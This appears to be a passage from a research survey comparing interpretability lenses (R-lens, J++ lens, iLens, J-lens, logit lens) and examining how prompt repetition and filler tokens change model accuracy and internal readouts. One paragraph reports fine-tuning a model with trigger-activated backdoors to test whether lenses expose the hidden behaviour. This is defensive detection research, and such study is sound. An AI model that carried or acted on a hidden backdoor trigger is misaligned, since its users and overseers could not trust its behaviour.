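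### The R-lens: a different backward pass

Three newer lenses try to improve on the J-lens. The R-lens changes only the backward pass. The Hugging Face collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched J-lens and R-lens pairs for eight models, so researchers can compare the two directly.

The change comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The shares should add up to the output, but shares computed from ordinary derivatives often don't. The R-lens therefore freezes the same factors as the detached Jacobian in the normalizations and MLP blocks, but leaves attention unchanged.

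The R-lens also corrects a form of double counting. Many MLP blocks multiply two numbers, $g$ and $u$, that both depend on the activation. If $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, their product is 6. The derivative of the product is 3 with respect to $g$ and 2 with respect to $u$. Multiplying each derivative by its number and adding the results gives $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$, twice the true product. The R-lens halves both terms, which gives 6. In a deep model, such errors may compound across layers, so the lowest layers should benefit most from the correction.

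In tests by its developers on known intermediate concepts in several families of models, the R-lens placed the concept in the top ten more often than the J-lens in all but the smallest models, where it had no advantage. The gain grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, and the J-lens only from layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. In nearly all the models, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy on 30 multi-hop questions more than removing J-lens or logit lens directions did.

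Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the early layers lack readable concepts or the J-lens fails to read them. These results show that, at least in the larger open models, the J-lens misses some readable concepts in the early layers. The early readouts may still differ in kind from later ones. For example, "Japan" at the word "sushi" could be a simple association that the model would represent whether or not the question required it.

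### The J++ lens: fewer noisy contexts

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, changed the average itself. The J-lens gives every source position equal weight, although some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens first sorts the activations at each layer into clusters of similar ones, eight in the version that Petrowitsch and colleagues describe. It computes a separate averaged Jacobian $J_{\ell,i}$ for each cluster and combines them with learned weights:

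$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

The learned weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts, and some weights are negative. Weighting each cluster by its share of the positions would give the ordinary average. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out tokens that keep appearing for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so reading an activation takes no more compute than with the J-lens.

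In a short, preliminary report, Ayonrinde and Lindsey state that the J++ lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. However, they learned its weights from tasks with known intermediate concepts, such as asking how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. This training partly rewards better scores on tasks of the same type, just as the tuned lens's training rewards predicting the output.

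Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. To test the lenses, they found the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights most and decoded them with each lens. A good readout would rank a word for the hidden behavior near the top.

The J++ lens ranked such a word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and higher than the J-lens did in 11. It put the word in the top ten in 11 settings. The J-lens gave a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 settings. But it rarely gave a better rank once the researchers combined the layers, because it raised the ranks of the same unrelated tokens at many layers. The J++ lens's filtering is meant to correct this.

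The advantage carried over only partly to activations. When the researchers decoded the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text, the J-lens and the J++ lens both improved the readouts for some backdoors but not others.

### iLens: running the upper layers in isolation

The iLens uses no averaged matrix at all. It takes a single activation and runs it through the model's real upper layers, but prevents it from drawing on any other position. With attention restricted in this way, each attention head gives a weight of 1 to the position itself. Starting from $v_\ell = h_\ell$, and leaving out the normalizations, each higher layer $k$ computes

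$$u_k = v_{k-1} + w_k\,\mathrm{Attn}^{\mathrm{self}}_k(v_{k-1}), \qquad v_k = u_k + w_k\,\mathrm{MLP}_k(u_k).$$

The model's output step then turns $v_L$ into a ranked list. The weight $w_k$ is 1 up to 80% of the model's depth and then falls steadily to 0.01. This weakens the last layers because they tend to replace concepts with the next token. If every weight were 0, $v_L$ would equal $h_\ell$ and the iLens would be the logit lens. The iLens needs no training or sample text, and it keeps the nonlinear steps that the J-lens approximates with a matrix.

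On the five text tasks, the iLens had the best average score in four of the five models in the earlier table, between 25.9 and 29.4. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also recorded the depth at which the concept first entered each lens's top ten. In Qwen3.5-9B, this happened on average at 50% of the model's depth with the iLens, 64% with the logit lens and 66% with the J-lens. The differences were larger for vectors that represent parts of an image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the iLens found the right concept in 55% of cases, the logit lens in 21% and the J-lens in 13%.

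No method was best on every task. On multi-hop questions, the J-lens beat the iLens in Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo. On misspelled words, comparing the activation with the model's input vectors found the correct word in 82% of cases in Qwen3.5-9B, while the iLens and the J-lens found it in less than 20%. Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a different prompt and lets the model continue, scored about 62% on arithmetic in three of the models, far higher than any lens.

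The iLens's strength also makes its readouts harder to interpret. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, suppose an early layer's activation contains only the clue "spins webs". The upper layers might derive "spider" from this clue during the readout. Because the method blocks all other positions, the activation must have contained the necessary information, but it may not have contained the concept. An early iLens readout therefore shows that the model's own layers can derive a concept from an activation, not that the model had already derived it by that layer.

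Banayeeanzade and colleagues also used the lenses to replace one concept with another at a single layer. The score is half the difference between the new concept's rise in the model's top ten outputs and the old concept's rise, averaged over layers. In Qwen3.5-9B, the iLens scored 27.9 and the original J-lens swap scored 4.7. The iLens edit has an advantage in this test because it calculates for each prompt which change would make the chosen word a likely output, whereas the J-lens's directions are fixed.

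Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens and the tuned lens as having little use for interventions, but the same experiments suggest that this depends on the model and the procedure. In Gemma 3 12B, edits based on the logit lens scored 2.7, ahead of the J-lens swap at 1.7 and J-lens edits that used the iLens's update rule at 0.7.

### A common benchmark

These comparisons are hard to combine into one ranking because they measure different things. Gurnee and colleagues use a concept's best rank at any layer, Banayeeanzade and colleagues average over all layers, and Ni and Zou count appearances in the top 100 within a chosen range. None of these scores penalizes wrong words that appear alongside the right one. WorkspaceBench is a benchmark for such lenses, and mischief recommends using its list of what a good workspace reader should do to decide which tasks matter.

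## What repeating the prompt does to accuracy and to the readouts

Including the same prompt two or more times in a model's input often improves its answers, although its weights and number of layers stay the same. If a concept became readable at a different layer in the second copy than in the first, the layer where it becomes readable would depend on how many times the text had appeared so far, as well as on the model and the lens.

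### Why a second copy could help

Because attention is causal, every token in the second copy of the prompt can attend to the whole first copy. When the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" is repeated, the clue "spins webs" is already available at the second "legs".

Repeating the prompt should help most when the question comes after the material it asks about. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) built such a task, NameIndex, in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. The model reads a list of 50 names and then the question "What's the 25th name?" Nothing marks the 25th name as important on the first reading, but the model has already read the question when it reaches the names in the second copy.

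A second copy of the prompt adds positions but not layers. Attention in each layer reads what the layers below have written, so if the model first forms "spider" at layer 22 in the first copy, the second copy can receive it at layer 23 at the earliest. The model could use results from the first copy at the bottom layer only if it wrote them out as text. "Spider" could still appear at a lower layer in the second copy, but only if the extra context let the lower layers work it out in fewer steps.

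### Accuracy when the model reads the prompt twice

Leviathan and colleagues tested seven models in February and March 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3. They used five standard benchmarks and two tasks of their own, NameIndex and MiddleMatch. In MiddleMatch, the model must find the item between two given items in a list. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the researchers ran each of these with the question first and again with the options first. This gave ten tests per model and 70 in all.

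A comparison counted as a win or a loss if the two conditions differed at a significance level of 0.1. The significance test uses only the questions that a model answered correctly in one condition and incorrectly in the other. When the models did not reason in writing, repetition won 47 of the 70 comparisons and lost none. The threshold is lenient, but if repetition had no effect, only about seven comparisons would pass it by chance, and some of those would be losses.

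The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the explanation from causal attention predicts. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's accuracy on NameIndex rose from 21% to 97%. Three copies of the prompt often did much better than two on both list tasks. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the gains did not come from input length alone.

The benefit almost disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step. Repetition then won 5 of 28 tests, lost 1 and tied 22. The researchers expected this because written reasoning often begins by restating the question, so the model makes its own second copy.

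Shaier's *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question in reading comprehension tasks, and Leviathan and colleagues report that this brought no gain. That is compatible with their own result, because if the passage comes first, repeating the question after it does not let any passage token attend to the question.

### Repeats and filler in mathematics

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models that had to answer mathematics problems immediately, without written reasoning. Each prompt began with ten solved examples. The model then saw the problem once, several times, or once followed by filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. The table gives accuracy on 907 mostly easy competition problems.

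| Model | Once | Five copies | Once, then filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% | 18.4% |

On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.2% with one copy to 55.1% with two and 60.4% with ten. It stayed at about that level up to 40 copies.

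Filler helped Opus 4.5 as much as repetition did, even though it contains no information about the problem. The kind of filler hardly mattered for this model, with accuracy at 50% for rows of dots and 51% for 300 words of placeholder Latin. A reader of the post suggested that the phrase "extra space to process the problem" in the instructions might have encouraged the model to try harder. Greenblatt therefore tested that wording without any filler, and accuracy was 45.8%, close to the original 45.2%. With filler but no explanation, accuracy was 50.4%, so the improvement evidently came from the tokens themselves.

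Several differences could explain why padding helped here but not in the tests by Leviathan and colleagues. Finding the 25th name depends on rereading the list, while arithmetic may benefit from any extra positions at which the model can compute. The sets of models also differed, and GPT-4o, which was in both studies, did not benefit from filler in either. Leviathan and colleagues also allowed models to write some text before the answer, while Greenblatt did not.

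Repetition may thus help in two ways, by letting tokens attend to text that originally came later and by adding more positions. How much each contributes varies between models. Qwen3 235B gained 4.2 percentage points from repeats but only a non-significant 1.1 from filler. On the arithmetic problems, ten copies raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 68.3%, but filler lowered it to 31.8%, so filler is not always a neutral way to add length.

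Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that the effect of filler depends on its content, the task, the model and the number of examples in the prompt. They tested 17 kinds of filler, including animal names and digits of pi. On four-digit multiplication in Qwen3 235B, the kinds that lowered accuracy most without examples raised it most with ten examples. Without examples, filler still helped when the researchers blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text. The model could not have used the filler positions to work on the question in that case, so the researchers suggest that filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention or how it treated positions.

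### Repeating only the informative tokens

Repeating the whole prompt is expensive for long texts, because it doubles the number of positions the model must store. PartRep, a method that Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, introduced, repeats only the tokens that the model found hardest to predict. The surprisal of a token $t_i$ is

$$-\log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

which is large when the preceding text made the token seem unlikely. A small network estimates which tokens have high surprisal from the activations at an early layer. PartRep then adds the top 15% of tokens to the end of the prompt, after the words "Pay attention to these key tokens".

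The table compares accuracy in Qwen 2.5-3B on the average of seven benchmarks, on MMLU (general knowledge) and on GSM8K (school mathematics).

| Prompt | Average | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 66.9% | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| Full repetition | 68.5% | 60.3% | 87.3% |
| PartRep | 68.3% | 63.2% | 85.5% |
| Full repetition, first copy deleted afterwards | 64.4% | 60.3% | 76.6% |

PartRep kept most of the average gain. Full repetition lowered accuracy on MMLU, and it did so in Gemma 4 as well, so the record of 47 wins and no losses does not hold for every model and benchmark. On GSM8K, the model could write up to 3,000 tokens, so it probably wrote out its working, and repetition still raised accuracy by about three points.

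Repeating tokens with high surprisal was much more effective than repeating random tokens or tokens with low surprisal. The gain therefore depends on which tokens are repeated, which is further evidence that extra positions alone do not explain the effect of repetition, at least in small models.

For the last row of the table, the researchers let the model process both copies, then deleted what attention had stored for the first copy. Average accuracy fell below that of the single prompt, although it stayed higher on some benchmarks. The drop suggests that the answer draws on both copies, though deleting the start of a text may also disturb attention in other ways. If it does draw on both, intervening on only the second copy could leave much of the relevant information in place.

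### Readouts over filler tokens

No published study appears to have applied the logit lens and the J-lens to the same prompt with and without repetition. Leviathan and colleagues list how token representations differ between repetitions as a direction for future work, and Greenblatt asks what interpretability tools would show on prompts with filler or repeats.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) answers much of this for filler. It studies two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions with known intermediate values. For example, "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" requires 74 and 6 before the sum, 80. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy only from 21% to 24% on such sums, but from 31% to 61% on chains of simple equations. Filler placed before the question did not help.

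The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, ranked only the number tokens, and counted how often the right value ranked first. With ten filler dots between the question and the answer, the first atomic number was clearest in the first few filler positions and the second in later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. Without filler, the sum was also clear at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers were weaker there and not clearly separated.

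For the equations, Brauer and colleagues compared the depth at which each value appeared. Without filler, the values appeared one after another in higher layers, all at the position where the model forms its answer. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of depth but spread across the dots. So the extra positions seem to have changed where in the text the model held each value more than the order in which the layers produced them. The researchers based this comparison on heatmaps for one task, so it does not establish that each value stayed at exactly the same layer.

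A readout on repeated text may simply be predicting the next token. Filler avoids this problem because the token after a dot is usually another dot. If a lens shows "74" at a dot, the readout is not simply a prediction of the next token. The earlier study *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) used the logit lens on a model trained to work with filler. A blog post on this work, *understanding hidden computations in chain of thought*, describes a transformer with only four layers that had to find three numbers that sum to zero. The study looked past the top-ranked token to other highly ranked ones and recovered the reasoning characters that filler had replaced.

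To test whether DeepSeek V3 uses the values at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues copied what attention had stored there from one question into another. They used 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from rank 96 to 11 on average when the model was answering the second. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

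A second transplant tested individual positions, using pairs of sums that shared the second atomic number but differed in the first. Transplanting all 53 filler positions moved the other sum's answer up by 70 ranks. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the logit lens had shown the first atomic number moved it up by 65, while transplanting the other 41 moved it up by 12. This is strong evidence that the model uses the positions found with the logit lens. The result does not identify a layer, because each transplant replaced the stored information at every layer.

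Baherwani and colleagues did compare layers, using a task in which Qwen3 235B had to count the variables in a piece of code. Animal names worked well as filler for this task, better than Fibonacci numbers. The researchers copied activations from the run with animal names into the run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying at layers 0 to 30 of the model's 94 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, while copying at layer 70 or above made accuracy worse. Copying the whole filler at layer 0 is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names, so success there is expected. The success at layer 30, about a third of the way up, and the failure near the top are more informative.

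### The two lenses on the same filler

Brauer and colleagues also fitted a J-lens to DeepSeek V3 and compared it with the logit lens on 244 sums the model had answered correctly. The table gives the layer and position where each value was most often the top number.

| Value | Best position and layer | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | "Filler:" label, layer 50 | 78.7% | 77.5% |
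| Second atomic number | A filler dot, layer 51 | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Sum | Answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% | 88.1% |

Both lenses give the same best layer and position for all three values, and their accuracies differ by at most two points. This suggests that the logit lens results on filler do not depend on the choice of lens. However, the best layers are at about L83 to L98, and the two lenses also largely agree in the upper layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could still disagree in lower layers, and comparing only the best layer and position would not show this.

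The J-lens in this test targeted the final layer and used only 100 passages. Brauer and colleagues report that such a lens raises all number tokens together in the first two-thirds of DeepSeek V3. Ranking only integers prevents this from affecting the comparison, but a lens targeting a slightly lower layer might give different readouts in the early layers.

### Internal studies of repeated text

Studies of repeated text have mostly examined how a model detects and continues a repetition, rather than whether repetition changes the layer at which the model represents an intermediate concept. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied prompts in which a name occurs twice. In Pythia 2.8B, it replaced the first MLP block's output with that block's output on a prompt without a repeated name. The results identify the block as an important early source of information about repetition, but they do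 not show that it specifically detects duplicates, because the replacement changed the block's entire output.

*Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) also found prominent changes immediately after the first MLP block in models that had begun to repeat themselves uncontrollably. The profile across the early layers was different when a request legitimately called for repetition, so repeated words alone are not enough to produce the same internal pattern.

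According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), Hiraoka and Inui found neurons in intermediate layers that detect repeated patterns and neurons in higher layers that strengthen copying. These neurons often act on the output of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and promote whatever followed it. These findings are compatible with the changes in early layers, since a model can register a repeated token in one layer and use the repetition to predict the next token only much later. Similarly, in the original logit lens post, the second "plasma" in a repeated phrase became GPT-2's top readout only in the last layers.

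The effect of a repetition can also change during training. At the point in training where Pythia 2.8B did worst on the repeated-name task, replacing the second occurrence of the name with a third name raised the model's measured preference for the correct name by 0.456. In the fully trained model, the same edit lowered it by 4.076. The repetition had lowered this preference earlier in training but raised it by the end, so results from one model may not carry over to another at a different stage of training.

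### A question placed before the passage

The J-lens has provided more direct evidence of what a second reading might change. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the same short passage after two different questions. One asked for the passage's next word, and the other for a property of the text, such as that word's part of speech. They read the J-lens at every token of the passage. Since the passage was identical, any difference in the readouts had to come from the question.

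In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When the question asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and no word meaning "adjective" appeared among the top ten tokens anywhere in the passage. When the question asked for the part of speech, such words appeared at three positions and Claude answered "adjective". In another passage, "past" appeared only when the question asked when the events took place. The predicted words fitted the grammar in every case, so the model must have represented the grammatical property under both questions. The question changed whether it also represented the property in a form close to its name.

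Instructions had a similar effect on counting in the line-width test. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude beforehand to silently count the characters in each line, the J-lens showed "forty" at the end of a 40-character line.

A repeated prompt creates the same situation whenever the question follows the passage. The model reads the first copy of the passage before it has seen the question and the second copy afterward. We should therefore expect the J-lens to show some concepts at the second copy that it did not show at the first. This is an inference from an experiment in which the passage occurred only once. That experiment also did not compare the J-lens with the logit lens or test at which layer the model used the new concepts.

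### How copying can imitate a change in the readout

Repeated text makes the next token easy to predict. In the spider prompt, many tokens could follow the first "webs", but at the second "webs" the model can copy the "is" that followed the first. A lens that closely follows the model's next-token prediction may therefore give sharper readouts at lower layers, even if the model represents "spider" exactly as before.

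This can be misleading. Suppose a lens gives only three tokens a meaningful score at some layer. At the first "webs", it scores "spider" 3, "is" 2 and a third word 0. At the second "webs", copying raises the score of "is" to 6 and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Position | "spider" | "is" | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "webs" | **0.71** | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Second "webs" | 0.05 | **0.95** | 0.00 |

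In the second copy, the readout is sharper and its top token is now the correct next token, so the lens has improved by both measures. But "spider" ranks lower, which makes the concept seem weaker even though its score has not changed.

This effect should be strongest in the tuned lens, followed by the logit lens. It should affect the J-lens less in the middle layers, and there is some evidence for this in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy an unrelated sentence while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. The J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". It switched to the next token of the copied sentence only in the final layers. Copying therefore does not necessarily displace other concepts from the middle layers. But repetition can still affect the J-lens, because it also shows words that the model is likely to produce later, and a repeated text contains many of these.

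A second difficulty is that readouts differ between correct and incorrect answers. When Brauer and colleagues combined DeepSeek V3's readouts across layers and filler positions, the sum of two atomic numbers was among the top two numbers in 21.7% of correctly answered questions but only 2.0% of incorrectly answered ones. If repetition increases the share of correct answers, the average readout will improve even if nothing changes on the questions the model could already answer. Researchers therefore need to compare the same questions with and without repetition, and to separate those the model answers correctly both times from those it answers correctly only with repetition.

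### A controlled comparison

Testing four versions of each prompt would distinguish between these explanations. All four should end with the same words, such as "Answer:", so that the lenses are applied to the same token each time.

| Version | Text before "Answer:" | What it adds to the single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single | The question | Nothing |
| Filler | The question, then dots | More positions |
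| Paraphrase | The question in other words, then the question | More positions and a second reading |
| Repeat | The question, then the question again | More positions, a second reading and exact copying |

The filler and the paraphrase should have as many tokens as the question. Comparing the filler with the single prompt then estimates the effect of extra positions. Comparing the paraphrase with the filler estimates the effect of a second reading, and comparing the repeat with the paraphrase estimates the effect of exact copying. These estimates are approximate because the effects may interact, and a paraphrase still shares some words with the original.

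The wording may also matter. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) used five wordings of one instruction and recorded the layer at which the logit lens settled on an answer for each. A comparison of prompts should likewise use several paraphrases and, given the results of Baherwani and colleagues, more than one kind of filler. It should avoid number sequences as filler if the intermediate concepts are numbers, because Brauer and colleagues found that digits in the filler made it harder to separate the model's own values from the surrounding text.

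The lenses should read the final token in all four versions and every word of the question in the paraphrase and repeat versions. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) examines whether the effect of repetition on retrieval depends on where one measures the prediction relative to the repeated block, and reports finding no earlier work on this question. Reading only one position could therefore give a misleading result. Comparing the activations in the first copy with those for the single question also provides a check on the code. They must be the same, because causal attention prevents the first copy from attending to the second.

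The concept should appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, so that the model cannot copy it from the text. Researchers should score it relative to an unrelated concept of the same kind, such as "spider" relative to "beetle". This removes changes that affect all animal words equally, and a stronger prediction of "is" cannot change which of the two ranks higher. Ni and Zou used a similar control and also removed any token shared by two of the concepts they were comparing. Researchers should also fix the layers in advance, as Ni and Zou did, because choosing the best layer separately for each version of the prompt could lead them to mistake noise for a change in depth.

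The last part of the test replaces "spider" with "ant" at one layer at a time, using each lens's directions in turn. The lowest layer at which this changes the answer from "8" to "6" indicates roughly when there is a "spider" component to replace. The highest such layer indicates when the model has finished using that component at that position. Together with the readouts, the swaps would distinguish several outcomes.

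| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| After the repeat and the paraphrase, but not the filler, both lenses show "spider" at lower layers and swaps work at lower layers | A second reading lets the model form and use the concept earlier |
| The same change also occurs after the filler | Additional positions are enough |
| The readouts change only after the repeat, and swaps work at the same layers as before | Copying has changed the readouts |
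| The logit lens shows "spider" at lower layers, but the J-lens readouts and the swaps do not change | The concept was already there and is now closer to its output direction |
| "Spider" appears at more positions but at the same layers | The concept has spread along the text without moving in depth |
| Accuracy improves, but neither the readouts nor the swaps change | The gain comes from information that neither lens reads |

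The filler results make the fifth outcome the most likely for problems that a model solves in several steps. A second reading could have a larger effect on tasks such as finding the 25th name, but copying would be harder to rule out because the answer is in the prompt.

The swaps need to cover the first copy alone, the second copy alone, and both together. If a swap in the second copy fails, the model may have read "spider" from the first. If each single swap fails but swapping both copies succeeds, that would show that either copy can supply the concept.

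The test also requires a model with open weights that benefits from repetition and responds to swaps. DeepSeek V3 has a fitted J-lens and improved with repetition in Leviathan and colleagues' tests, but its gain from repetition on Greenblatt's competition problems was not significant. Qwen3.6-27B responds to swaps on about half of questions with an unstated step, but a researcher would first have to measure whether repetition improves its answers to those questions.

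## Why two lenses can disagree about one layer

In Gemma 3 4B, the J-lens ranks "spiders" first at layer 22, but the logit lens does not show "spider" until after layer 26. At least five explanations are possible. The layer may represent the concept in different coordinates from the output. The lenses may estimate different things, or one of them may be inaccurate. The concept may lack a one-token name, or the model may store the concept in a form it cannot report. Several of these explanations can apply to the same activation, so each needs its own test.

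### Different coordinates

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* favors the first explanation. It presents the J-lens as a correction to the logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, a page in Oliver's Notes, likewise attributes the logit lens's early failures to mismatched coordinates rather than missing information. It lists three sources of mismatch: early activations have a different typical size, they lack offsets that later blocks add, and later layers may rotate the vectors.

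A difference in size alone cannot change the readout's ranking, because the final normalization removes it. Adding a constant vector would correct a missing offset. Only a rotation or a similar change requires a matrix to correct.

Early activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are unlikely to be simply rotated versions of the final ones. The tuned lens can learn both a matrix and a constant, and learning such a rotation would have reduced its training loss, but in the first third of the model it relied almost entirely on the constant. The matrix could still have missed a rotation of content that has little to do with the next token, or training may have stopped too soon.

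The three blocks in the CKA map do not show whether two layers of one model share coordinates, because CKA ignores rotations and could be high either way. Elie reports CKA scores of around 0.5 to 0.7 between two different models at the same relative depth, although the models have no coordinates in common.

### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* by moving the outputs of neurons between layers. A neuron here is one entry of the long vector in the middle of an MLP block. It adds $aw$ to the residual stream, where $a$ is its activation, a single number, and $w$ is a fixed vector. Moving its output means adding $aw$ at a different layer. In the earlier quarter-turn example, $(1,0)$ stood for "spider" at the middle layer and "ant" at the last, so moving the output of a neuron that writes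 $(1,0)$ from the middle layer to the last would change what it adds from "spider" to "ant".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They conclude that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis. They use the J-lens to interpret the output vectors. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the Gospel of John.

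The J-lens results conflict with a strictly fixed basis, in which every neuron's output would have exactly the same effect on the final activations wherever it entered the stream. A layer has several times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so their output vectors normally span the whole space, and $J_\ell$ would have to be the same matrix at every layer, apart from scale. Since $J_\ell$ is the identity at the last layer, the J-lens would then match the logit lens at every layer. In Claude, however, the two lenses' vectors are nearly at right angles up to L33.

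The actual finding is weaker, since it covers "most layers" and holds only "roughly", and it comes from other models. It is compatible with the J-lens results if the upper layers mostly leave existing directions alone and add new content based on them. Let the first entry of a two-entry stream stand for "spider" and the second for the clue "spins webs". Suppose that the layers above add three times the clue to the "spider" entry:

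$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A neuron that writes $(1,0)$ raises the final score of "spider" by 1 whether it writes below these layers or above them, so the meaning of $(1,0)$ is the same in both places. But the J-lens vector for "spider" is the first row of $J$, $(1,3)$, which is 72 degrees from the logit lens vector, $(1,0)$. For the activation $(0,1)$, which contains only the clue, the J-lens gives "spider" a score of 3 and the logit lens gives it 0. The lenses disagree even though no coordinates have changed, because the J-lens includes the upper layers' usual response to the clue.

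The example is limited because a neuron that writes the clue, $(0,1)$, promotes "spider" only if it is below these layers. Such outputs would be exceptions to a fixed basis. They might be rare, or the change in basis might be concentrated in a few layers.

A concept's direction can also turn while each neuron's output keeps its meaning. If one neuron writes $(1,0)$ for spiders at layer 10 and another adds $(0,2)$ at layer 20, the total turns by 63 degrees, from $(1,0)$ to $(1,2)$. A turning concept direction is therefore not evidence that the layers have changed coordinates. Such additions could explain the rotation that Henry (2026) reports in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, a post on an independent research blog. Henry tracked the direction that separates a concept from its opposite and identified the layer where it stops turning. In 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept, removing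 the direction at that layer suppressed the concept more than removing it where the separation was clearest. For negation in GPT-2 XL, removal at the settled layer left 31% of the separation, compared with 59% at the layer of clearest separation. Gemma models were an exception, with removal at the settled layer working better in only 44.1% of cases. Some of the advantage may arise because a later removal leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept.

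Moving the concept itself from one layer to another would be better evidence. Researchers could estimate the direction $c$ for "spider" at layer 22 from average activations, without a lens, and then add it at layer 30, once unchanged and once multiplied by the average Jacobian from layer 22 to layer 30. If the coordinates have changed between the layers, only the transformed vector should strengthen "spider"; otherwise, both should.

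### Different targets

Two lenses can also disagree because they estimate different things. For example, on the prompt about a planet's color, "Mars" and "red" can both be correct readouts of the same activation.

A test in which Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude whether it noticed an unusual thought illustrates the difference. When they began its reply with a claim to have detected one, the most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" in the user's message, at the comma after "If so". The researchers then injected the J-lens vector for "lightning" into that message. Claude named lightning only when its reply reached the point of identifying the thought. The injected vector affected a much later word without changing the immediate output, so a lens aimed at the next token would not be expected to show it.

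In another experiment, the researchers showed Claude a series of choices between A and B that ended with A. They told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and then answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Swapping the components for these words between the two versions reversed Claude's choice in both. A lens that predicted the answer perfectly would show only "A" or "B", not the plan that led to it.

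A word can also appear only in the logit lens because the two lenses have different targets. Oliver's Notes point out that a later component may suppress a word that ranks highly at some layer. If the upper layers usually remove 90% of the "spider" component, the J-lens includes this removal in its average and gives "spider" a tenth of the score it would otherwise have, while the logit lens does not account for the removal. The J-lens may also miss a word whose effects in different contexts cancel out.

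Researchers can test whether two lenses disagree because they have different targets by adding different questions after the same passage and comparing each lens's top word within the passage with the model's output. Causal attention prevents the added text from changing the readouts within the passage. If the logit lens matches the next token and the J-lens matches the answer to a later question, neither lens has failed. If no question produces the J-lens's word, and swapping that word changes no answer, different targets are a poor explanation for the disagreement.

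The two lenses' targets become more similar towards the output. In Elie's open models, at most a quarter of a small change's immediate effect reached even the next token, and only 3% to 6% did in the deepest layers. In those layers, the J-lens mostly measures effects on the current position, which helps explain why its readouts converge with the logit lens's.

### Inaccurate estimates and favored tokens

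The J-lens has no added constant, so it cannot favor common words in the same way as the tuned lens. It can still favor the same tokens on every prompt, because activations have a shared part. If $m$ is the average activation at a layer, the score of a token with J-lens vector $v$ is

$$v^\top h = v^\top m + v^\top(h-m)$$

before normalization. The first term does not depend on the prompt. Suppose it gives "the" a score of 4 and "spider" 0, and the second term gives "the" 0 and "spider" 3. The readout ranks "the" first, although the only word this prompt has strengthened is "spider". The length of the vectors matters as well. A token with a long J-lens vector tends to get scores far from zero, in either direction, so it will reach the top more often by chance.

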